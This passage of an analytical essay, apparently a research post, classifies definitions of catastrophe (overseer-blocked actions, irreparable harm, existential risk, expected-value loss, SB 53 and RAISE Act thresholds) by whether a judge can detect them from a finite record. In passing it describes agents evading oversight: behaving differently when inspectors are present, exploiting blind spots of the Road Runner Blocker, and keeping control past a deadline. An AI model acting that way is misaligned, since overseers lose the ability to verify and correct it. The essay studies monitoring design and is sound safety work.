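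Repeated runs are even less useful for "Lost option". A hypersafety property that holds for a system still holds after some of the system's histories are removed. The requirement that recovery always remain possible is different, because removing the histories in which someone fits the spare pump would violate it. This requirement is hyperliveness, since any finite collection of logs can continue with the supply up forever. If the operators could reset the city to the day the pump broke, one successful repair would prove that recovery had been possible, but no number of failed attempts would prove it impossible. Clarkson and Schneider explain more generally that an observer can see what a system permits but not what it rules out.

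A judge can turn a k-safety requirement into an ordinary safety property by running k copies of the system side by side and recording their steps in a single log. The council could monitor blame for poisoning this way if it had two identical test plants, but it can't do so for the real city, because there is only one and nobody can reset it.

### Bounds on risk

Two policies can have the same set of possible histories and still differ in risk, if poison is unlikely under one and likely under the other. A set of histories therefore doesn't determine the risk unless it records probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider include each step's probability in the history. In *Probably Safe or Live* (2014), Katoen, Song and Zhang attach probabilities to the branches of a tree and study sets of such trees.

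Their definitions of "safe" and "live" match "universally safe" and "universally live" above, except that the trees now include probabilities. Their examples use a threshold of 0.5 and events called a and b. The table adapts these examples to the waterworks.

| Requirement on the policy | Class | Can a finite-depth tree prove a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(poison eventually appears) ≤ 0.001 | Safe | Always |
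| Pr(the agent eventually returns control) ≥ 0.999 | Live | Never |
| Pr(the agent stays at its test site until an audit passes) ≥ 0.999 | Neither | Sometimes |

If the total chance of poison is above 0.001, then for some n the chance of poison within n steps is already above 0.001, and the tree up to depth n proves the violation. The requirement to return control is live because the agent could still return control on every branch that hasn't ended. The audit requirement can be broken with or without a finite part of the tree showing it. An agent with a 1% chance of leaving the site at the first step has already broken it. An agent that is certain to stay forever and never pass an audit also breaks it, but no finite part of the tree shows this. Katoen and colleagues also give a rule for finding the safe part of such formulas, which here is that the agent has at most a 0.001 chance of leaving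 early.

A bound of "at most" can be a safety property when the same bound written as "less than" is not. In one of their examples, a process ends in b with probability 0.4 at each step, ends elsewhere with probability 0.4, and otherwise continues. The chance of having reached b is 0.4 after one step, 0.48 after two and 0.496 after three. It approaches 0.5 but never reaches it in a finite number of steps. The process violates "less than 0.5" because its total chance is exactly 0.5, but no finite-depth tree proves the violation. A council that wants its bound to be a safety property should therefore write "at most one in a thousand" rather than "less than one in a thousand".

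One of their lemmas is wrong as stated. According to it, the intersection of two live requirements is live if they have at least one tree in common. The two offices' rules about valve 4 are a counterexample if each must hold with probability 1. Each rule is live, and a tree with no alarms satisfies both, but after an alarm no extension satisfies both. The classification of the three requirements in the table doesn't depend on this lemma.

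"Safe" means less here than it does for single histories. A finite-depth tree contains every branch up to some step, with its exact probability, but a judge at the waterworks sees only one branch and no probabilities. The council would have to test the policy repeatedly to estimate them.

### What repeated runs can establish

Suppose the council can run the same policy many times under the same conditions, with independent results. If the chance of poison in each run is above one in a thousand, the probability that n runs are all clean is less than 0.999ⁿ, which is below 5% when n is 2,995 and below 1% when n is 4,603. After 2,995 clean runs, the council can therefore reject the hypothesis that the risk is above one in a thousand. This test would pass a policy with a risk that high less than 5% of the time. The same test for a risk of one in a million would need about three million clean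 runs.

Poisoned runs are stronger evidence. A policy that respects the bound poisons the water in its first run with probability at most 0.001, so a judge who rejects every policy whose first run shows poison will wrongly reject, on average, at most one acceptable policy in a thousand. But this judge misses most bad policies. A policy with a 1% risk, ten times the limit, passes a single run 99% of the time.

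No number of runs can prove that a policy meets the bound or violates it, because any policy whose risk is strictly between 0 and 1 could produce any finite sequence of clean and poisoned runs. A judge who requires certainty would never reach a verdict, so the council has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong.

The council also has to stop each test run eventually. If it stops them all at step 1,000, it learns only about the chance of poison by then. If that chance is too high, so is the total chance, so the tests can provide evidence for a conviction. If it is low, the danger may still come later. For the requirement to return control with probability at least 0.999, the tests can instead provide good evidence for an acquittal, if almost every agent has returned control by step 1,000. If few have, the others may still do so later. Katoen and colleagues similarly remark that statistical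 model checking, which estimates such probabilities from sample runs, is limited to safety properties.

These figures are also valid only if the tests resemble the real waterworks. An agent that acts differently when inspectors are present could pass every test and still exceed the bound in the city. If the agent learns from one run to the next, the council isn't testing the same policy each time.

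### Giving the judge a model

Besides the history, the council could give the judge a model of the waterworks, such as a simulator or a full description of the agent and its surroundings. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) takes this approach for hyperproperties by combining monitoring with an analysis of which histories the system can produce. The analysis may make it possible to monitor a requirement that no monitor could usefully check otherwise.

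With a model that includes the state of the spare pump, "Lost option" can be defined on single histories. The model determines which histories are feasible, and the requirement is then a safety property, as it was for "can never recover". The judge still has to read the log to find out whether and when the city lost the option.

For "Blame", the judge needs a model that gives more than the possible histories and their probabilities. Suppose a hidden part in valve 4 is equally likely to be in its left or right position, and the log doesn't record which. In one world, the left position poisons the water whatever the agent does. In the other, the left position poisons the water if the agent opens the valve, and the right position poisons it if the agent waits. Each action leads to poison with probability 1/2 in both worlds, so their trees and probabilities are identical. But if the agent opens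 the valve and poison appears, waiting would have kept the water clean only in the second world.

A judge who knows how the valve works and where the part was can settle the question. In general, if the model gives exactly one alternative for every history, blame becomes a condition on single histories again, and C contains the poisoned histories whose alternatives stay clean. The council would still have to choose the alternative and decide whether an agent is to blame if it only makes an inevitable poisoning happen sooner.

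"Risk" can't be reduced to a property of single histories. A judge who knows the policy and every probability can in principle calculate the chance of poison before the first step. If that chance is above one in a thousand, every history of the policy counts as catastrophic, including those in which the water stays clean forever. Otherwise none does, even if the water is poisoned. The judge can use the log to check whether the model is right, but the verdict that follows from the model is the same whatever the log contains.

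The council could instead define a history as catastrophic if, at some step, the chance of poison given the log so far rises above one in a thousand. With the model fixed, this is a condition on single histories, and the requirement to avoid such histories is a safety property. But this definition differs from the original. A policy whose risk is one in a million at the start can still exceed the new threshold later, though the probability that it ever does so is at most one in a thousand. Under the original definition, that policy is acceptable whatever happens. Under the new one, any history in which its risk exceeds the threshold is catastrophic, often before any poison reaches the water.

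## Published definitions of catastrophe, classified

The council wrote its definitions for one waterworks, and most of them fell neatly into a single class. Definitions from researchers, philosophers and legislators fit less neatly, and their class often depends on one word, such as "irreparable", "permanently" or "contribute". For each definition, we need to know which histories lie in C, whether a judge can convict on all, some or none of them, and what the judge must assume.

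### Catastrophe in learning theory

A learning agent usually finds out that an action is bad by trying it. If the requirement is a safety property, that is too late, because the first violation already puts the history in C. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) therefore places a human overseer between the agent and its environment, who sees each proposed action and replaces any catastrophic one with a safe one. The overseer also decides what counts as catastrophic, since the paper defines catastrophic actions as "actions that the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances".

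C contains every history with at least one such action, so a judge can always convict a history in C. The overseer can give the verdict just before the action takes effect. This assumes that the overseer reviews every action and would give the same answer to the same case each time.

Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network, the Blocker, to copy the decisions a person had made during four and a half hours of Atari play, because nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where dying on the first level counted as the catastrophe, it reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still one in every 10,000 frames. The definition was as decidable as before, but the Blocker applied it less accurately than the person it copied.

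Saunders and colleagues also chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid by changing course at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong often can't be avoided this way, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. A judge can identify the catastrophe as soon as the agent loses the point, but to prevent it the overseer would have had to block an earlier move that looked harmless.

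Another model, the catastrophe MDP, defines catastrophe by states instead of actions. In an MDP, or Markov decision process, the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Every state in a catastrophe MDP is safe, dangerous or corrupt. A catastrophe is impending in a dangerous state and has happened in a corrupt one. If C contains the histories that reach a corrupt state, a judge who can work out the state from the log can convict every history in C. A judge who has only a list of candidate worlds may have to wait, because the same log can correspond to a safe state in one world and a corrupt state in another.

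In this model, the agent should stay out of corrupt states and, from a dangerous state, reach a safe one with probability 1. For a single history, this gives the same pattern as "Audit", in which the agent must reach safety and avoid corruption until then. An agent that stays in danger for ever violates this requirement, but its history has no bad prefix. However, if every step in danger carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the agent has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 such steps, and the probability that it stays in danger for ever without a catastrophe is zero.

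### Irreparable harm

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean "any kind of irreparable harm", which includes a serious medical error as well as an act of bioterrorism. C contains the histories in which someone suffers harm that nobody can repair. Whether harm is irreparable depends on what people can do, so this definition behaves like "can never recover". Once the judge knows which histories are feasible, the requirement is a safety property and conviction is always possible. If the judge instead treats every continuation as feasible, no harm is irreparable and C is empty.

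Their mathematical model doesn't use this event directly. At each step t the agent receives an input xₜ and chooses an action yₜ. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for T steps is the product

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

A 99.9% chance at each of 1,000 steps gives only 37% overall.

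Learning theorists normally add up payoffs and require the average shortfall per step to go to zero. Suppose every action a mentor takes has a payoff of 1, and the agent copies the mentor except at one step, where its payoff is 0. Over 1,000 steps the agent's average shortfall is only 0.001, but the product of its payoffs is 0, so a catastrophe is certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore subtract the agent's product from the mentor's and require this difference to go to zero as T grows. The agent may ask the mentor for help, but the rate at which it asks must also go to zero.

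Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm whose rate of asking for help goes to zero does arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even with a mentor who avoids catastrophe with certainty. They also give an algorithm that avoids catastrophe while its rate of asking goes to zero, if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting and advice about one input approximately applies to similar inputs.

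The product is a probability, so a bound on it belongs under "Risk". A judge who reads 1,000 lines without a catastrophe can't tell whether the chance of getting that far was 37% or 99%. Plaut and colleagues likewise note that their agent never sees its payoffs, because in the real world "one only observes whether catastrophe occurred, not its probability". The paper's definition of catastrophe as irreparable harm and the objective built on it are therefore classified differently.

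The later paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes catastrophes as "errors that immediately ruin the entire attempt" and notes that this description is informal. "Immediately" puts the catastrophe at the error itself, so the description fits only cases in which the act is also the point of no return. In the example of the poison and the antidote, the act, the point of no return and the death came at three different steps, so the description does not fit it.

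The "Heaven or Hell" problem from Plaut and colleagues is such a case. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. A judge who knows how this world works can identify a catastrophe after one line of the log, but a judge who sees only the rewards can't do so even after a million low ones. Plaut and colleagues also warn against the common practice of comparing an agent with the best that anyone could do from its present position. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because all actions there are equally bad. Scoring agents this way removes from C exactly the histories with irreparable errors.

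### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Philosophers who write about existential risk apply the word "catastrophe" to all of humanity, so the history is now the record of a civilisation. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the field its standard definition: an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

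In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) divides existential risks into four classes. He defines all four in terms of technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it.
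- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them permanently.

Avoiding premature extinction is a safety property, because a finite history can always show that premature extinction has occurred, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the classification. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if another intelligent species later evolves. An observer would have to outlive humanity to identify the catastrophe.

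No finite record can prove permanent stagnation, because progress could always resume. Bostrom's subclasses include unrecovered collapse, in which humanity loses much of its technology and never regains it, and recurrent collapse, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. The first resembles the water supply that stays down for good, and the second resembles the one that fails every night. Bostrom adds that the probability of staying in a cycle falls as the number of cycles grows. As with a permanent outage, an endless cycle has probability zero unless the chance of ever breaking out falls towards zero.

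Extinction and stagnation together make a familiar pattern. To avoid both, humanity has to reach technological maturity at some step and survive at every step before it, just as the water agent has to pass an audit and stay at its test site until then. A judge can convict on extinction, can never convict on stagnation, and can acquit humanity of both when it reaches maturity. (The other two classes then remain open.)

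In the definition of flawed realization, "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw, so this class again depends on what the judge knows to be possible. It also requires a value judgement about what counts as dismal. The judge may also be unable to see the flaw. In one of Bostrom's examples, machine intelligence without conscious experience replaces biological intelligence, and the record of such a civilisation might look splendid.

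Toby Ord's shorter definition of an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Greaves, 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia in this definition, as three ways humanity can get locked into a bad set of futures.

Changing "never recovered" to "unrecoverable" moves collapse from one class to another, as changing "will never" to "can never" did for the water supply. If the survivors could rebuild civilisation in any century but never do, their history is a catastrophe only under the first wording, and no judge could establish that from the events up to any given time.

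The same is true of dystopia. A tyranny might last forever even though its subjects could overthrow it in any year. Many people would call that a catastrophe, and "permanently" in Bostrom's definition seems to cover it, but no record, however long, can show that the subjects will never revolt. A judge can therefore confirm extinction from the record alone and unrecoverable collapse with enough knowledge of the world, but can never confirm that a dystopia will last forever if it could still be overthrown. Under a definition that includes all three, a judge can confirm a catastrophe only in some cases.

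Greaves considers defining "potential" as the value of the best future that is still possible. Let B(h) be the value of the best feasible history that begins with h. As the record grows, B can fall but never rise, because extending the record can only rule out feasible histories. If catastrophe is defined as B falling below some level, every record on which this has happened is a relative bad prefix, so the judge can always identify the catastrophe from a finite record.

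Greaves rejects this meaning for two reasons. First, perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity atom by atom. B would then never fall, and C would be empty. Second, under a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, the best future is still possible, so B hasn't changed, but almost everything people hoped for has become very unlikely. She takes this as a reason to define potential by expected value.

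### Expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had proposed such a definition, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". To state it for a judge, let V(h) be the expected value of the future given the record h, counting immediate and painless extinction as zero, as Greaves does. Choose a fraction α. Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. If V is positive before step n, the event at that step is a catastrophe when

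V(w[n]) < (1 − α) V(w[n − 1]).

Every quantity in this inequality is known at step n, so the judge can declare a catastrophe when the event occurs, without waiting to see whether the loss is permanent.

Suppose the future is worth 100, and a dictatorship takes over, leaving a 1% chance of complete recovery and otherwise nothing of value. Expected value falls from 100 to 1, and the judge convicts at the takeover. If the last hope of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which is another catastrophe. If the people escape instead, it rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an existential eucatastrophe. It offsets the earlier catastrophe, but the takeover still counts as one. C therefore includes some histories that end well, which is why the judge can always convict.

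By contrast, Greaves points out that if one defines catastrophe by the value actually lost, nobody living just after the takeover can be certain that a catastrophe has occurred, because the dictatorship may turn out to be short.

The inequality tests only one step at a time, so it misses slow declines. If expected value falls by 1% every year, less than 1% of it is left after 459 years, although a large fraction is never lost in a single year. One of Greaves's versions compares any two times, so it covers this decline.

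It is harder to decide which probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective ones. Greaves replies that if the laws of physics are deterministic, the objective chance of the actual future is always 1, so no event ever changes the expected value. One can use the chances from a less fundamental theory, such as a theory of politics, but then somebody has to choose the theory.

If the probabilities are instead those that the evidence supports, which event counts as the catastrophe depends on whose evidence is used. In an example that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has used AI technology to make itself permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes for a revolt. If the others discover the truth years later, expected value given their evidence falls sharply that day. Someone judging from that evidence would therefore classify the discovery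 as the catastrophe, even though it did no harm and only revealed the catastrophe that had already happened.

Greaves prefers to ask what the discovery would cause. Finding out about the lock-in doesn't cause it, so under this test the takeover is a catastrophe and the discovery isn't. This solves the problem, but it requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. As with blame, the judge then needs more than the record and its probabilities.

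### Casualty thresholds in law

Legislators have defined catastrophe by harms that can be counted. California's SB 53 regulates developers of frontier models, which are AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" requires death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property loss or damage. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the harm must also arise from "a single incident" to which the developer's model will "materially contribute", and the model must be doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

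New York's RAISE Act has changed since the legislature passed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the 2025 bill's threshold for "critical harm" as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the governor signed a final version on March 27, 2026. The amending bill on the New York State Senate's site repeals and replaces the whole article that the 2025 bill added, so the old threshold can't be assumed to apply. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the agreed amendments as bringing the act closer to California's, including its use of "catastrophic risk". The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

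The death threshold doesn't affect the classification. Because deaths are irreversible, once the record shows a 51st death from one incident, no continuation can bring the total back to 50, so the record up to that death is a bad prefix. The judge can always identify a violation, though perhaps decades after the event if the victims die slowly.

Property loss is harder to classify because it can be reversed. Suppose an AI agent steals $1.2 billion and the police recover all of it a week later. If a loss counts from the moment it occurs, the theft completes a bad prefix. If recovery cancels the loss, the theft doesn't complete one, and whoever applies the law has to set a deadline for returning the money.

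A verdict can depend on what counts as "a single incident". If one plan kills 30 people in March and 25 in June, and these are separate incidents, neither passes 50. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes an earlier draft of the California bill, which had the wider phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and a threshold of 100 people. With the wider phrase and the final threshold, a judge could add the two groups of deaths together and convict in June. Later events might also show that two incidents were really one. A conviction stays correct as long as later events can only join incidents. If they could also split one incident into two, a conviction at the 51st death might later prove wrong.

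"Materially contribute" raises a question of cause, which may be impossible to answer from the log alone, for the same reasons that apply to blame. The exclusions listed in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) include harm to which the model did not materially contribute and risks from publicly accessible information. If someone makes a poison with a model's help, the judge has to know what the model added to what the poisoner could have found in a library. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the bill New York considered in 2025 had a narrower test, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

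A legislature could avoid the causal question by defining a catastrophe in terms of a court's final ruling that the model contributed to the harm. The ruling is an event in the record, so the judge can convict once the court issues it. But harm that never reaches a court would then not count as a catastrophe.

The analysis so far concerns the harm, but California defines a foreseeable and material *risk* of that harm. A developer can create such a risk without anyone dying. Counting deaths can't establish whether it did so, because that depends on probabilities and on what someone could have foreseen.

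### Decidable proxies

Many of these definitions become easier to judge when made cruder, but the crude version may leave out the worst cases. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a totalitarian regime that takes control of the earth, rules for thousands of years with no chance of escape, and ends when a supervolcano kills everyone. If catastrophe means extinction, the judge doesn't identify one until the eruption, thousands of years after most of the damage was done. Greaves observes that replacing evaluative language with descriptive language often narrows a definition, though she thinks this can help people focus on the important cases.

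The legal thresholds would exclude a permanent seizure of power that caused no injury or damage. California's list of model behaviors includes evading a developer's control, but this meets the definition only if it also leads to enough casualties or damage.

The usual response is to make the proxy too broad, so that it triggers early. Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, and accepted that it would also block harmless actions. They explain that one can start with a very cautious threshold and raise it until the agent can learn its task. California and New York also set an earlier trigger by requiring developers to report certain safety incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California's deadline is 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death.

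How wide must a proxy be if it is to miss nothing? For two of the council's definitions there is an exact answer.

**Theorem 8.** Let D be a catastrophe set whose requirement is a safety property. If D contains every history in "No handback", then there is a number N such that D contains every history in which the agent has not returned control by step N. If D contains every history in "Permanent outage", then for each step n there is a number N(n) such that D contains every history in which the supply stays down for the N(n) steps after step n.

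For "No handback", suppose that no such N exists. Then for every N, some history outside D has no handback in its first N steps. The prefixes of these histories that contain no handback form an infinite tree. Each log has finitely many successors, so the tree has an endless branch, which is a history without any handback. This history is in D and must have a bad prefix with respect to D. But every log in the tree also begins a history outside D, so none of them can be a bad prefix, which is a contradiction. For "Permanent outage", the same argument works with a tree of logs in which the supply is down at every step after n.

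So a proxy that misses no catastrophe always contains a deadline, even if its author never mentions one. The council might prefer to watch for warning signs, such as a cut cable to the control room, but it would then miss an agent that keeps control without cutting the cable. Warning signs are enough only if the judge knows that every feasible catastrophe begins with one of them.

There is also no best proxy. Any proxy that covers "No handback" also counts as catastrophic some histories in which control does return, such as one where it returns a step after the deadline. Removing one such history from D gives a proxy that still covers "No handback" and has one fewer false positive. The requirement remains a safety property, because adding a single history to a closed set leaves it closed. The council could repeat this forever, so the theory doesn't give it a stopping point.

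The reply to the objection is therefore correct that a decidable definition need not drop the worst cases. But the proxy also counts some histories as catastrophes unnecessarily, and whether that is acceptable depends on which histories they are. For the water supply, few people would mind a deadline of a month, because a month without water is terrible even if the water then returns.

The drawbacks of using a proxy are much greater for permanent stagnation, and here the objection seems stronger than the reply. By the same argument, a proxy that catches every case must set a deadline for humanity to reach technological maturity. Bostrom regards a delay of even several million years as brief when judging whether humanity's future went well. A deadline that allows for such delays is useless as a warning, while one within anyone's lifetime would classify as failures civilisations that he would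 count as successes.

Another option is to define catastrophe by expected value. A judge can apply such a definition at the time of the takeover, and it doesn't need a deadline. The difficulty is then in estimating the probabilities, and the people who most need a common verdict may disagree about them.

An agent can also find a way around an early trigger. In Road Runner, the agent found situations where the Blocker failed to recognise a catastrophe. A wide margin on the quantity the proxy measures doesn't help if the agent can cause the harm without changing that quantity.

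It seems best to keep both definitions, using the original to state what the council wants to avoid and the proxy to decide when somebody has to act. If the council confuses the two, it may treat the 31st day without water as proof that the water will never return, or treat an agent that has stayed within every limit as harmless.

### The definitions compared

The table gives the class of each definition and the assumption it rests on. It includes two definitions that came up earlier, Christiano's oracle and Cohen and Hutter's events.

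| Definition | A history is catastrophic if | Can a judge convict? | What the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues: actions the overseer deems unacceptable | the agent takes such an action | Always | The overseer checks every action and is consistent |
| Christiano's oracle | the oracle marks some episode as catastrophic | Always | The oracle never withdraws a mark |
| Cohen and Hutter's events | the event happens at some step | Always | The log shows everything that defines the event |
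| Catastrophe MDP | it reaches a corrupt state | Always | The judge can work out the state from the log |
| Plaut and colleagues: "irreparable harm" | someone suffers harm that nobody can repair | Always | The judge knows what people can repair |
| Plaut and colleagues: low chance of avoiding catastrophe | (no set of histories fits) | Never from one history | The judge doesn't already know the probabilities |
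| Bostrom: premature extinction | humanity dies out before technological maturity | Always | The judge survives, and nothing that evolves later cancels the extinction |
| Bostrom: unrecovered collapse | humanity loses its technology and never regains it | Never | Recovery always remains possible |
| Ord: unrecoverable collapse | at some step recovery becomes impossible | Always | The judge knows which recoveries are feasible |
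| Lasting dystopia | a tyranny never ends, though it could | Never | An escape always remains possible |
| Bostrom: potential permanently curtailed | any of these things happens to humanity | Sometimes | "Permanently" includes losses that people could have reversed |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: loss of expected value | one event removes a large fraction of expected value | Always | Everyone accepts the same probabilities and values |
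| SB 53: casualties | more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury in one incident | Always | The record settles what one incident is and what the model contributed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (since repealed): "critical harm" | at least 100 people die | Always | The record settles whether the developer's activities caused the deaths |
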